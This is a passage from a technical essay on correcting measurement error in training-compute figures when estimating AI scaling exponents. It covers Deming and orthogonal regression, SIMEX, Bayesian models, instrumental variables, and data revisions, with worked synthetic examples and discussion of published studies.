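Repeated measurement can be used to estimate the size of the error. If two methods of estimating a model's compute have independent errors of equal variance, each method's error variance is half the variance of the difference between their results. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) compared estimation methods and expected most compute figures to be accurate within a factor of about two. If "most" means two thirds, the standard deviation of the error is about 0.3 in log10 units. But errors that both methods share cancel in the difference, so two estimates that both leave out a second training run will agree and both be too low.

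Checking some of the records against the truth avoids this problem. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (Shaw and Shepherd, 2026) describes a study of 10,335 mothers and their children based on hospital databases. A nurse checked 996 records by hand, chosen by stratified random sampling, and found that childhood asthma was wrong in about a tenth of them. Because of the sampling, the researchers could apply the error rates to the rest. AI developers, however, choose whether to disclose compute. Outsiders can compare their own estimates with the disclosed figures, as Epoch AI did, but the errors may well be larger for companies that disclose nothing.

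### Light from nanoparticles

In nanotechnology, a moment correction has changed the conclusion of a published study. Researchers often fit a power law to the brightness of fluorescent plastic particles as a function of their radius. An exponent of 3 would mean that brightness is proportional to volume. Pintar, Madison and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Error Models Enable Accurate Correlation of Nanoscale Properties and Structures*, re-examined two studies of similar particles whose true size distribution was known from reference data. They multiplied each fitted exponent by

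(recorded spread ÷ recorded mean)² / (true spread ÷ true mean)²

where the spread is the standard deviation of the radius. For a narrow range of sizes, the spread divided by the mean is roughly the standard deviation of the logarithm, so this factor is approximately one over the reliability ratio.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Excess spread in recorded sizes | 13% | almost 40% |
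| Fitted exponent | 4.0 ± 0.1 | 3.04 ± 0.09 |
| Corrected exponent | 5.10 ± 0.25 | 5.45 ± 0.16 |

The second study had concluded that brightness was proportional to volume. After the correction, both studies imply that brightness rises much faster than volume, and their exponents are far closer together. This agreement is encouraging because the formula does not guarantee it. The corrected values still depend on the type of error. In simulations, the second correction was accurate when the sizing errors multiplied the true size, but almost 10 percent too small when they added to it.

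Pintar and colleagues did not rely on the correction for another dataset, where it would have multiplied the exponent by 5.3, from 3.35 to about 18. Neither of their error models could reproduce those measurements. Where reference data are missing, they use the uncertainty that the experimenters reported, but they warn that people often underestimate it, which would make the correction too small. Compute figures usually have the same problem, since nobody has a reference distribution of true training compute.

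### Deming and orthogonal regression

Deming regression requires the ratio of the two error variances instead of the size of either. Let δ (delta) be the variance of the errors in log excess loss divided by that of the errors in log compute. If V_y and V_w are the variances of the recorded values and C is their covariance, then

slope = [V_y − δV_w + √((V_y − δV_w)² + 4δC²)] / (2C)

In the synthetic example, V_y is 0.025, V_w is 1.25 and C is −0.15. If all the noise in the loss is measurement error, δ is 0.0025/0.25 = 0.01, and the formula gives the correct slope, −0.15.

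Orthogonal regression is the special case in which δ equals 1. It minimises the sum of the squared perpendicular distances from the points to the line, and it assumes that log compute and log excess loss have equally large errors. Here the errors in compute are ten times larger, so orthogonal regression gives 0.121 and hardly corrects the estimate.

A more serious problem is what statisticians call equation error. Real models would not lie exactly on the line even if every record were perfect, because some developers have better methods than others. Warton and colleagues give the example of the human brain, which is so large for our body mass that humans would lie off the line for other mammals even if every weight were measured perfectly.

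Suppose the total scatter in log excess loss is 0.15, of which measurement noise still contributes only 0.05. A researcher who knows the measurement errors precisely would again set δ to 0.01. But V_y is now 0.045, and the formula gives an exponent of 0.256. Halving the excess loss would then seem to take 15 times as much compute instead of 100. The formula overcorrects because it treats scatter from differences in methods as if it came from errors in compute. *The Use and Misuse of Orthogonal Regression in Linear Errors-in-Variables Models* describes this overcorrection as the typical result of ignoring equation error.

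Including the equation error in δ would fix this and give 0.15 again, but it requires estimates of both the equation error and the error in compute. An estimate of the error in compute is enough to use the moment correction, which doesn't depend on the scatter in the loss.

### Reduced major axis regression

Reduced major axis regression, also called standardised major axis regression, appears to need no information about errors. Its slope is the standard deviation of y divided by that of w, with the sign of their correlation. This equals the geometric mean of the forward and reverse estimates, so it always lies between the two bounds. In the synthetic example the slope is 0.141, which is close to the true value only by luck. With a scatter of 0.15 it becomes 0.190. Removing all error from the compute records would then make the estimate worse, raising it to 0.212.

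The method gives the right slope only if true variation along the line makes up the same share of the variance in both variables, and there is no reason to expect that for compute and loss.

Biologists have argued for decades about using the reduced major axis in allometry, the study of how body parts and other traits scale with body size. Exponents matter there too, because theories predict that brain mass rises as body mass to the power 2/3 or 3/4. Supporters of the method point out that least squares gives a flatter line than the main axis of a cloud of points, even with perfect measurements. Warton and colleagues tend to prefer the reduced major axis for summarising how two traits vary together, since the choice of which trait to treat as the outcome is often arbitrary. For example, humans can be described as having large brains for their bodies or small bodies for their brains. But they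 reject the common view that the method deals with measurement error, and they recommend subtracting the error variances first.

Critics object that the method is biased when the scatter in y is much larger than in x, as simulation studies cited in *Pitfalls and Possibilities in the Analysis of Biomass Allocation Patterns in Plants* found. *Ordinary least squares regression is indicated for studies of allometry* (2016) recommends least squares in its title. Researchers still differ in which method they use. A study of ant eyes, *Conservative whole‐organ scaling contrasts with highly labile suborgan scaling differences*, used least squares because its measurement error was small compared with its equation error, while a study of damselfly legs, *Expanded tibiae enhance male mating success in the damselfly Platycnemis phyllopoda*, fitted lines by both methods.

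The case for least squares is stronger for scaling exponents than it is in biology. Forecasters want to know how the loss changes as compute rises, so variation caused by better or worse methods should be treated as variation in the loss. Errors in compute then need a separate correction.

### Adding error on purpose

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, measures how quickly extra noise flattens the slope and uses this to infer the slope without any noise. The researcher still has to know the error variance, and then follows these steps:

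1. Fit the slope to the recorded data.
2. Add random errors to log compute, with a variance equal to that of the existing errors, and refit. Repeat this many times and average the slopes.
3. Do the same with larger or smaller amounts of added error.
4. Draw a curve through the average slopes and extend it back to the point where the total error is zero.

In the synthetic example, the original slope is 0.12. Adding as much error variance as the records already contain lowers it to 0.10, and adding twice as much lowers it to 0.086. Zero error corresponds to adding minus one times the existing variance. A quadratic curve through the three slopes gives an estimate of 0.146 at that point, while a straight line gives 0.136.

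The choice of curve matters more when the errors are large. With a date control, the three slopes are 0.075, 0.05 and 0.0375, and the quadratic gives 0.11, which recovers only half of the slope lost to attenuation. The correct curve for a straight-line regression has the form b/(c + added error) and would give 0.15 in both cases. *Extrapolation Estimation for Nonparametric Regression with Measurement Error* (2021) shows that simulation is unnecessary with this curve, because setting the added error to minus one in the formula gives the moment correction directly.

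Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, compared SIMEX with regression calibration, which for a linear regression amounts to the moment correction. Across their simulations, SIMEX had a median bias of −19 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for regression calibration. The 95 percent confidence intervals from SIMEX typically contained the true value only 85 percent of the time. They also applied both methods to data on blood pressure and kidney function in pregnant women, where a single blood pressure reading had a reliability of 0.6. Regression calibration raised the uncorrected slope of 1.18 to 2.04, and SIMEX raised it to 1.67.

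SIMEX is more useful when no simple formula exists, for example when the researcher fits a loss floor together with the exponent. It can also handle records of different quality. *Measurement errors in control risk regression* uses SIMEX to combine medical studies, each with its own known error variance. A researcher could likewise add more noise to less reliable compute records.

### Treating true compute as unknown

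A Bayesian model starts from a probability distribution for everything unknown and updates it with the data. Here the unknowns include the true compute of every model. Three equations connect them, with x again standing for true log compute:

- recorded log compute = x + error
- x = starting level + g × date + spread around the trend
- log excess loss = a − γ(x + p × date) + scatter

The standard deviation of the error in the first equation can differ from model to model, so the researcher can take it directly from Epoch AI's confidence grades. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values for all the unknowns, drawing more probable combinations more often. The spread of the draws for γ measures the exponent's uncertainty.

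Suppose a model in the synthetic example has recorded compute ten times the average for its date. Before considering its loss, the best estimate of its true compute is 5.4 times the average if the record is graded Confident, 2.6 times if Likely and 1.7 times if Speculative. The loss then shifts the estimate further. A moment correction can also use the grades, by averaging their error variances, but it gives Speculative and Confident records equal weight.

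The second equation is essential because, without it, a researcher might give each true value a flat prior, treating every amount of compute as equally plausible before seeing the record. That treats the error as Berkson error, and the estimated exponent falls back to about 0.12.

This approach can include other knowledge about the data. A shared error term for each developer would account for guesses that affect all its models. Any compute figure inferred from benchmark scores should be treated as missing. The researcher can also specify a range for the error size instead of a fixed value. However, when the variables are roughly normal, the data give little information about where in that range the true size lies, so the estimated exponent depends on the starting assumptions. In the synthetic example without a date control, if the error size is between 0.3 and 0.7, the exponent could be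 anywhere from 0.129 to the upper bound of 0.167.

### What AI studies have done

AI researchers usually report uncertainty without correcting the bias. In a 2024 study, for example, Ho and colleagues added a loss floor and estimated that compute requirements halved every 8.8 months, with a resampled interval of 4.2 to 18.7 months. Such an interval measures only sampling noise. Each resample contains the same errors in compute, so in the synthetic example the resampled exponents would cluster around 0.12.

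The bias gets worse if an analyst draws a new compute figure for every model from its confidence interval, refits the slope each time and reports the range of results. The draws add a second error to the one already in the record, which is the same as the first step of SIMEX without the extrapolation, and the average exponent drops from 0.12 to 0.10.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) largely avoids attenuation by design. It studies the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, as measured by the evaluator METR. It estimates the effect of compute from two families of open models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and uses outside compute estimates only to find the growth rate of compute over time. Compute is the outcome in that trend, so classical errors in the compute estimates do not bias it. The resulting estimate of algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold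 a year. Its interval combines 10,000 resamples of the METR data with random draws around the estimated effect of compute. The interval therefore includes sampling uncertainty in that effect, but two model families are a narrow basis for estimating it.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) estimates how much computing power contributes to research on computer vision, and warns that noise in its compute figures could make the effect look too small. The figures are noisy partly because they cover only the final training run, and the share of compute spent on earlier trials differs between projects. The study averages several estimates of each model's compute, which reduces the error but does not correct the slope for the error that remains. In the synthetic example, averaging two estimates with independent errors would raise the fitted exponent from 0.12 to 0.133. The gain would be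 smaller if both estimates relied on the same guess about utilisation.

Li and Ni correct for bias, which raises the correlation between their two difficulty scores from 0.64 to 0.88 across 50,000 images. They could measure the noise directly by retraining their models with new random seeds. Outsiders have no such way to measure the error in their estimates of a closed model's compute, and published exponents corrected for errors in compute are hard to find.

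## Instrumental variables

An instrument lets us correct the slope without knowing how large the errors in compute are. It is a third variable that is correlated with true compute but not with the error in recorded compute or with anything else that affects the loss. In 1928 the economist Philip Wright used rainfall as an instrument to separate the supply of butter from the demand for it. Rain affects supply by making grass grow but does not affect how much butter people want. Olav Reiersøl gave the method its name in 1945, when he applied it to mismeasured variables.

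### The instrumental-variable slope

As before, recorded log compute is w = x + u and log excess loss is y = a − γx + e. If z is the instrument, its covariances with loss and recorded compute are

cov(z, y) = −γ cov(z, x) + cov(z, e)

cov(z, w) = cov(z, x) + cov(z, u)

When z is unrelated to both e and u, the last term in each line is zero. Dividing the top line by the bottom one then gives

slope = cov(z, y) / cov(z, w) = −γ

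Least squares is the special case in which recorded compute is its own instrument. It fails because w contains the error u.

An instrument must satisfy relevance and exclusion. Relevance means that it is correlated with compute, which can be checked in the data. Exclusion means that it is related to the recorded loss only through true compute and is unrelated to the error in the compute record. With a single instrument, the data cannot confirm exclusion because e and u are unobserved, so the case for it has to rest on knowledge of how the data arose. If z is correlated with e, the estimated slope is off by cov(z, e)/cov(z, x), so even a slight failure of exclusion causes a large bias when the instrument is only weakly correlated with compute.

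Researchers with several instruments usually combine them by two-stage least squares. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (Londschien, 2025) explains the method using a well-known study of schooling and wages. The first stage regresses years of schooling on the instruments, which include whether a man lived near a college. The second stage regresses wages on the predicted schooling. For AI models, the first stage would predict recorded compute. With one instrument and one input, the estimate equals the ratio above.

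In *Measuring Measurement Error*, Pancost and Schaller (2021) used 2,552 instrumental-variable regressions from 323 economics papers to infer how noisy the inputs were. They estimate that noise makes up over 30 percent of the variation in the average input, compared with 20 percent in the synthetic example.

### Two estimates of the same compute

The simplest instrument for a compute estimate is another estimate of the same quantity. Suppose every model in the synthetic example has one estimate from parameters and tokens and another from chips and training time. Their errors are independent, each with variance 0.25. The estimates share only true compute, so their covariance is its variance, 1.0. The token-based estimate has a covariance of −0.15 with log excess loss, so using it as the instrument gives a slope of −0.15/1.0 = −0.15.

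Two-stage least squares gives the same answer. Regressing the hardware estimate on the token estimate gives a slope of 1.0/1.25 = 0.8. The predicted values have a variance of 0.8 and a covariance of −0.12 with log excess loss, so the second-stage slope is −0.12/0.8 = −0.15. With 100 models, the standard error is about 0.010, or 0.025 with a date control, which is slightly smaller than with the moment correction.

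However, the errors must be independent. If their covariance is 0.1, the denominator rises to 1.1 and the estimated exponent falls to 0.136. Controlling for date increases the bias because it leaves only 0.25 of the true variance, and the estimate becomes 0.15 × 0.25/0.35 = 0.107.

Some errors affect only one method. Utilisation matters for the hardware estimate but not for 6ND, and it can vary a great deal within one project. *Thomson* (2026) reports measured utilisation of 85 percent in continued training of a small model on more text, but 35 percent, give or take 16.5 points, in the first stage of reinforcement learning. Other errors affect both methods. An analyst might take the token count and the chip count from the same leak, or adjust one estimate after seeing that it disagrees with the other.

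Swapping the two estimates, so that the hardware figure becomes the instrument for the token figure, cannot detect shared errors, as Snell (2025) shows in *OLS Estimation when Two Noisy Measures of a Regressor are Available*. Both versions have the same inflated denominator, so both give 0.136. Snell instead adds lagged values and cubes of each measure as further instruments and tests whether they all imply the same slope. These tests need a lot of data to detect shared errors. In one simulation, such errors biased the estimate by 39 percent, but with 100 observations the tests detected them only a third of the time.

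Swapping the two estimates' roles does reveal Berkson error. Suppose the analyst assumes one utilisation rate for every run, so that true compute varies around the hardware estimate, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimated exponent is still 0.15 when the hardware estimate is the instrument, but it is 0.20 when the token estimate is, because the hardware estimate varies less than true compute does.

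This method requires two independent estimates, and few developers disclose enough to produce them. When a developer does, as Meta did for Llama 2-70B, the estimates contain little error to correct. For a closed model, both estimates may be guesses.

A second estimate also cannot correct the bias that arises when developers choose compute after seeing how well their methods work, the problem Whitfill raised. The second estimate depends on true compute, so it is correlated with method quality whenever true compute is. In the earlier example, method quality had a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude and a correlation of 0.5 with compute's deviations from its trend. With a date control, least squares on the noisy records gives an exponent of 0.11. Using the second estimate as an instrument removes the attenuation and raises the exponent to 0.225, which is further from the true 0.15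 because the attenuation had offset part of the upward bias from method quality.

### Other candidates

Abraham Wald proposed in 1940 to split the data into low and high groups and draw a line through their averages. Others have used each observation's rank as an instrument. If the groups or ranks are based on recorded compute, they contain its errors, since models with overestimated compute tend to fall in the high group. With normally distributed compute and errors, grouping and ranking both give an exponent of 0.12, the same as least squares. Grouping by release date avoids this problem because the date is known, but it violates the exclusion restriction because methods improve over time. If they improve threefold a year, using the date as an instrument gives an exponent of 0.27.

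**Earlier values.** A developer's previous model is a natural instrument, since a developer that used a lot of compute last time probably did so again. Griliches and Hausman note that repeated observations of the same units can replace some of the outside information about errors. But the errors in successive records must be unrelated, and for AI models they often are not. Epoch AI, for example, estimated the compute of Claude Opus 4 from that of an earlier Claude model. Snell avoids using a measure's own past values for this reason. If, after removing the date trend, successive models have a correlation of 0.6 in true compute and 0.5 in their errors, the estimated exponent is 0.082, hardly better than the 0.075 from least squares. A developer's skill also persists, so its previous compute is probably related to the quality of its current methods.

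**Higher moments.** In the 1940s, the statistician Roy Geary found a way to correct the slope without any additional variable. If w and y are deviations from their averages, his simplest estimator is

slope = average of w × y² / average of w² × y

If the errors are independent of true compute and of each other, the numerator is γ² times the average of x³ and the denominator is −γ times the same average, so the ratio is −γ. The formula works only if the distribution of true compute is skewed. In the synthetic example it is symmetric, so the average of x³ is zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Arthur Lewbel and others later developed the idea by using powers and products of the data as instruments.

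These estimators make strong assumptions about the errors. They also need the true relationship to be a straight line, because a slight curve can look like skewness. *Measurement Errors in Investment Equations* found that the estimators gave unstable and economically meaningless coefficients on real investment data, which had lasting differences between firms and uneven scatter. AI data have lasting differences between developers and compute records of very uneven quality, so the estimators would probably do no better. They also don't correct the bias that arises if compute is related to method quality.

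Only a shock from outside AI development could address the bias from both measurement error and developers' choices. Chip prices are a possible instrument, since cheaper chips lead developers to use more compute. But these prices are similar for all buyers at a given time, so controlling for the date removes most of their variation. They may also fail the exclusion restriction, since better AI methods increase demand for chips and can raise their price.

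Export controls are more promising because they affect developers in some countries and not others. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* explains that the US controls of October 2022 aimed to limit China's access to AI chips and chipmaking tools. A researcher could compare Chinese and American developers before and after the controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) does something similar for four policy dates between 2022 and 2024, but it measures how often programmers copied software projects on GitHub rather than model capability.

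The controls probably fail exclusion. According to *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), Chinese laboratories used better training software to train leading models on chips that the controls still allowed. Suppose the controls halved a developer's compute, a drop of 0.3 orders of magnitude, but prompted software improvements that offset 0.1 of that drop. The developer's log excess loss would rise by only 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the estimated exponent would be 0.03/0.3 = 0.10 instead of 0.15. *Whack-a-Chip* also reports that major Chinese firms still obtained restricted chips, which weakens the controls' relevance as an instrument. Firms with restricted chips have a reason not to disclose them, so the controls may also be related to errors in the compute records.

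| Instrument | Removes classical error | Handles compute chosen in response to methods | Main problem in AI data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second compute estimate | If the errors are independent | No | Estimates rely on the same sources |
| Groups or ranks of recorded compute | No | No | They contain the same errors |
| Release date | Yes | No | Methods improve over time |
| Previous model's compute | If errors do not persist | No | Errors and skill both persist |
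| Higher moments | If true compute is skewed | No | Uneven errors and curvature |
| Chip prices | Yes | In principle | Little variation at any one date |
| Export controls | If they do not affect reporting | In principle | Developers changed their methods |

### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it barely predicts compute. The denominator of the slope estimate is then close to zero, so small chance variations in it can change the estimate a lot. Two-stage least squares also becomes biased towards the ordinary least squares estimate, because the first stage partly fits the noise in recorded compute and carries some of it into the second stage. Hausman explains that this bias grows with the variance of the measurement error and the number of instruments, and shrinks as the instruments predict compute better. Adding many weak instruments can therefore make the estimate worse.

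The usual check is the first-stage F statistic, which measures how much the instrument improves the prediction of recorded compute relative to what chance alone would. With one instrument and no controls, it is R²/(1 − R²) × (n − 2), where R² comes from the first stage and n is the number of models. Researchers commonly want F above 10, a rule Londschien traces to a result by Staiger and Stock. Above that value, the bias should be at most 10 percent of the least-squares bias, and a nominal 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true value at least 85 percent of the time. In the synthetic example, 10 percent of the least-squares bias is only 0.003.

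By this test, a second compute estimate is a very strong instrument. With 100 models, F is about 174, or 32 with a control for date. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends an adjusted F, called the effective F statistic, when scatter is uneven or errors are correlated over time. AI data would need this adjustment because compute records range from published totals to guesses.

A valid but weak instrument can be worse than none. *Embrace the Noise* (Dong and Millimet, 2023) argues that ignoring measurement error is sometimes fine, and the synthetic example includes such a case. If the instrument's correlation with recorded compute is only 0.2, the first-stage F-statistic is about 4 and the standard error of the exponent is about 0.04, which is larger than the bias of 0.03 that the instrument is meant to remove.

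Anderson-Rubin intervals remain valid however weak the instrument is. To test a candidate exponent γ₀, the researcher calculates y + γ₀w for every model and regresses it on the instrument. If γ₀ is correct, the effect of true compute cancels and the result is unrelated to the instrument. The interval contains every value that the test does not reject. If F is below about 4, the 95 percent interval is infinitely long, as it should be, because the data cannot rule out even absurd exponents. *Instrumental Variables* (2014), a review of the field, describes how this approach became a standard response to weak instruments.

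### Curved laws

The instrumental-variable slope assumes that log excess loss falls along a straight line, which requires the researcher to know the floor E. As in controlled experiments, a floor that is too low overstates excess loss by a percentage that grows with true compute. Any relevant instrument is related to true compute, so even an otherwise valid one is also related to this error. It therefore fails exclusion, and the slope estimate remains biased.

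The alternative is to estimate the floor by fitting the curve to raw loss, but two-stage least squares doesn't generally work for curves. An error in log compute shifts the predicted value by the same amount everywhere on a straight line, but on a curve the shift depends on the slope at the model's true compute. The residual is therefore related to the instrument again. Hausman calls the naive use of instruments in nonlinear models the "forbidden regression".

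A single power law with a floor is a mild case. If log compute has an error u, the predicted excess loss is multiplied by 10^(−γu). For normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, this factor averages 1.015 at every level of compute. Fitting the curve so that its residuals are unrelated to the instrument and its square then leaves γ and E correct and distorts only the constant K, by 1.5 percent. This requires the errors to be equally large for all models. With the error sizes from Epoch AI's grades, the average factor is 1.005 for Confident records and 1.05 for Speculative ones. If the records went from Confident to Speculative over four orders of magnitude of compute, the exponent would be too high by roughly 0.005.

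Precision is a bigger problem, because the instrument now has to identify the floor as well as the exponent. Even in controlled experiments, estimates of the exponent were several times less precise when the floor was unknown.

For other curves, Hausman describes methods that use a second measurement of the input. He and his colleagues applied one to household budgets, using a family's spending in the next quarter as the second measurement of its usual spending. The first version worked for polynomials, and Susanne Schennach later extended the approach to general curves. These methods may be unnecessary for a capability index, since its relation to log compute is close to a straight line.

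### Instrumental estimates from AI data

No published study appears to have used an instrument to estimate how loss or capability depends on training compute. Mertens and colleagues use ordinary least squares and find that ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. Among major developers, the increase is 1.10 for models with below-median compute and 0.47 for those above. Attenuation could explain part of that gap, because compute estimates are least certain for the largest proprietary models. A real decline in the benefit of compute could also explain part of it. A good instrument would help separate these explanations.

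Forecasts already rely on slopes estimated without an instrumental variable. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a slope equivalent to about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index per tenfold increase in compute, and consider it the best-measured term in their model of how AI could accelerate its own development.

Researchers have used instruments for other questions about AI. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports one instrumented coefficient of 0.69 with an Anderson-Rubin interval of 0.32 to 1.07. The ordinary interval is the same, so the instrument is probably not weak. But capability is an input in that study, not the outcome.

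*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the closest study to the question of scaling. It examines whether AI companies can replace research compute with more researchers. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of research compute to staff rises when wages rise by one percent relative to the price of compute. If σ is above one, AI systems doing research might accelerate progress even with fixed hardware. If it is below one, a shortage of compute for experiments would probably hold them back.

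Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Staff numbers come from the data company PitchBook, compute prices from cloud rental rates, and wages from financial statements where available and otherwise from sources such as job postings. Their baseline model, with a separate constant for each company, is

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / compute price)

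Their frontier-experiments model assumes that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models. Larger models then make each experiment more expensive, which adds a term for training compute:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / compute price) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

Least squares could be misleading if, for example, researchers became more productive, which might raise both their wages and the compute each uses. Whitfill and Wu therefore use the local wage for skilled workers, adjusted for exchange rates, as an instrument for the relative price of labour. They argue that local wages affect a company's choice between compute and staff only through what the company has to pay its staff.

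| Model | σ, least squares | σ, instrument | First-stage F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.58 (0.34) | 2.77 (0.31) | 124.9 |
| Frontier experiments | −0.10 (0.18) | 0.13 (0.38) | 9.9 |

The instrument hardly changes either estimate, but the choice of model reverses the conclusion. The baseline estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. It fell from above one to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method, although they describe all their checks as qualitatively similar.

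Using local wages as the instrument does solve one problem, because they are unaffected by errors in the labs' staff numbers. For DeepMind and some years of OpenAI, the wage is total staff spending divided by the number of staff, so an error in that number affects both sides of the regression and pulls σ towards one.

In the frontier-experiments model, the instrument is close to weak. Local wages and training compute both rose over time, so controlling for training compute removes much of the instrument's useful variation. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for such overlap. If two inputs have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is multiplied by 1 − ρ². In its data on US productivity and research, a correlation of 0.974 reduced 67 years of data to the equivalent of about three. For Whitfill and Wu's instrumented estimate of 0.13, the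 usual 95 percent interval runs from −0.6 to 0.9. A more cautious calculation that allows for there being only four companies gives −1.1 to 1.3, which includes values above one.

### The fixed share of research compute

Whitfill and Wu did not have data on research compute for each company and year. They assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the frontier-experiments model, training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation. Subtracting its logarithm from both sides leaves

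−ln(staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / compute price) − σ × ln(training compute)

The estimate of σ now depends only on how staff numbers respond to prices at a given level of training compute. It can still be nonzero, since companies could hire fewer people when wages rise. But if a company responds to higher wages by keeping its staff and spending a larger share of its compute on research, the regression gives a σ of zero even though the company has substituted compute for labour. More generally, the estimate is too low by the percentage rise in the true research share for each 1% rise in the relative price of labour.

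Noise in training compute also pulls the estimate towards zero. Because training compute and the relative price of labour rose together, the noise shifts part of the negative coefficient on training compute to the price coefficient. If π is the percentage rise in training compute for each percent rise in the relative price, and r is the reliability of the training-compute figures after accounting for prices and company differences, then

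estimated σ = true σ × [1 − π(1 − r)]

In the baseline regression, compute per employee rises by about 2.6 percent for each percent rise in the relative price. Since staff numbers also grew, π is probably at least that high. With π = 2.6, a reliability of 0.9 lowers σ by about a quarter, and a reliability of 0.62 lowers it almost to zero. With less reliable figures, the estimate becomes negative, as it did under least squares, although σ cannot be negative in the economic model. The compute figures could well be this noisy, since they are outside estimates and Whitfill and Wu reuse the previous year's figure when a company released no major model.

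Local wages do not solve either problem. They are an instrument for the relative price, not for training compute, so noise in training compute still biases σ if local wages and training compute rise together. They also leave the research share fixed at one third. Solving both problems would require real data on research compute and a second instrument for training compute. Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2018), in *Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left*, recommend using a badly measured control as an outcome instead, to test the regression's assumptions. Here that would mean checking whether local wages predict training compute.

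Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier-experiments estimate could be badly wrong if the research share has changed. In their later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, they call the results inconclusive and cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. That would make the ratio of research to training compute nine to one instead of one to three. If the error were the same for every company and year, it would change only the constant and would not matter, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

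Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. Random assignment would satisfy exclusion by design, but they acknowledge it would be expensive. Two cheaper options are to run the experiment with AI systems in place of human researchers, or to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

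## Revised data and state-space smoothing

Instrumental variables and error corrections treat the records as fixed, but many change after publication. A developer may disclose a token count that outsiders had only guessed at, or an evaluator may repeat its tests. A fitted exponent can therefore depend on which vintage of the dataset (its version on a given date) the researcher downloaded.

Economists know this problem from national accounts. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) studied revisions to US gross national product, a measure of total output, in *News or Noise?*. Between 1975 and 1982, the Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated a quarter's output 15 days before the quarter ended. It issued new figures 15, 45 and 75 days after the end, revised the previous three years every July, and overhauled the accounts about every five years. The revisions were so large that if the estimate from 15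 days after the quarter showed no real growth, the final figure still had an 18 percent chance of being above 2 percent a year.

### News and noise

A first release contains noise if it equals the truth plus an error unrelated to the truth, as when a leak misstates the number of chips. A revision adds news if the first release was the best possible forecast at the time, so the revision could not have been predicted. An analyst who knows only a model's parameter count might record the compute that models of that size typically use. If the developer later publishes the token count, the revision is news.

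Noise is classical measurement error, so it biases the slope on compute toward zero. News acts as Berkson error and does not bias the slope. The table shows both cases for the synthetic example, where the error variance is 0.25 and the revised figure equals the true value. The revision is the revised figure minus the first release.

| | First release contains noise | Revision adds news |
|---|---|---|
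| Variance of first releases | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Variance of revised figures | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exponent fitted to first releases | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Slope of revision on first release | −0.20 | 0 |
| Slope of revision on revised figure | 0 | 0.25 |

Revisions reduce the variance of a series when they remove noise and increase it when they add news. In the news case, the early estimate is a good forecast of the revised value, and a good forecast varies less than what it predicts.

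News revisions are more of a problem in performance scores, where they leave the estimated slope unbiased only if they are unrelated to compute. A capability index may not meet this condition if it keeps the first scores of large, little-tested models too close to the average.

### Testing the revisions

The last two rows of the table are regression tests. One regresses the revision on the first release, and a coefficient clearly below zero indicates noise. The other regresses the revision on the revised figure, and its coefficient is positive if the revisions contain news. Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions to GNP growth had little correlation with earlier estimates but a strong correlation with later ones. The variance of growth also rose from one estimate to the next. Treasury bill rates and stock returns, which were known at the time, did not help predict the revisions. These results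 point to news, although Mankiw and Shapiro had only 29 quarters of data and warn that some of their tests had little power.

Many revisions contain both news and noise. If b is the coefficient from regressing the revision on the first release, the exponent fitted to first releases is 1 + b times the true one. In the noise column, b is −0.2, so dividing the fitted exponent of 0.12 by 0.8 recovers the true value of 0.15. Outsiders can therefore use revisions to estimate the reliability ratio, 1 + b, which they would otherwise have to guess.

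Estimating measurement error from revisions works only if the revised figures are close to the truth. *Estimating time variation in measurement error from data revisions*, a Bank of England study, points out that nobody can check this, because the true values remain unknown. If an analyst assumes the wrong utilisation rate and never corrects it, the error remains in every revised figure and tests based on revisions miss it.

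### When old figures are revised and new ones are not

*The Use and Abuse of "Real-Time" Data in Economic Forecasting* (Koenig, Dolmas and Piger, 2001) arranges data in a triangle, with a row for each period and a column for each vintage. Most researchers use only the latest column. Its early entries have gone through years of revision, while its last entries are first releases, so the relation between two variables can differ from the start of the column to the end.

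Suppose that in the synthetic example, disclosures have removed all error from the first four years of compute records but not from the fifth. With a date control, the fitted exponent is 0.15 for the older models and 0.075 for the newest. The effect of compute appears to halve only because the latest records still contain errors.

Koenig and colleagues propose using first releases of the outcome throughout, and recording the inputs for each period as they stood at the time. They tested this by forecasting US GDP growth in 1990–1997 from monthly figures on employment, industrial production and retail sales. The typical forecast error was 1.40 percentage points, compared with 1.71 when they fitted the same equation to the latest vintage available at each date, and 1.59 when they used only first releases, even for earlier months that the government had already revised. A consensus of professional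 forecasters had an error of 1.48.

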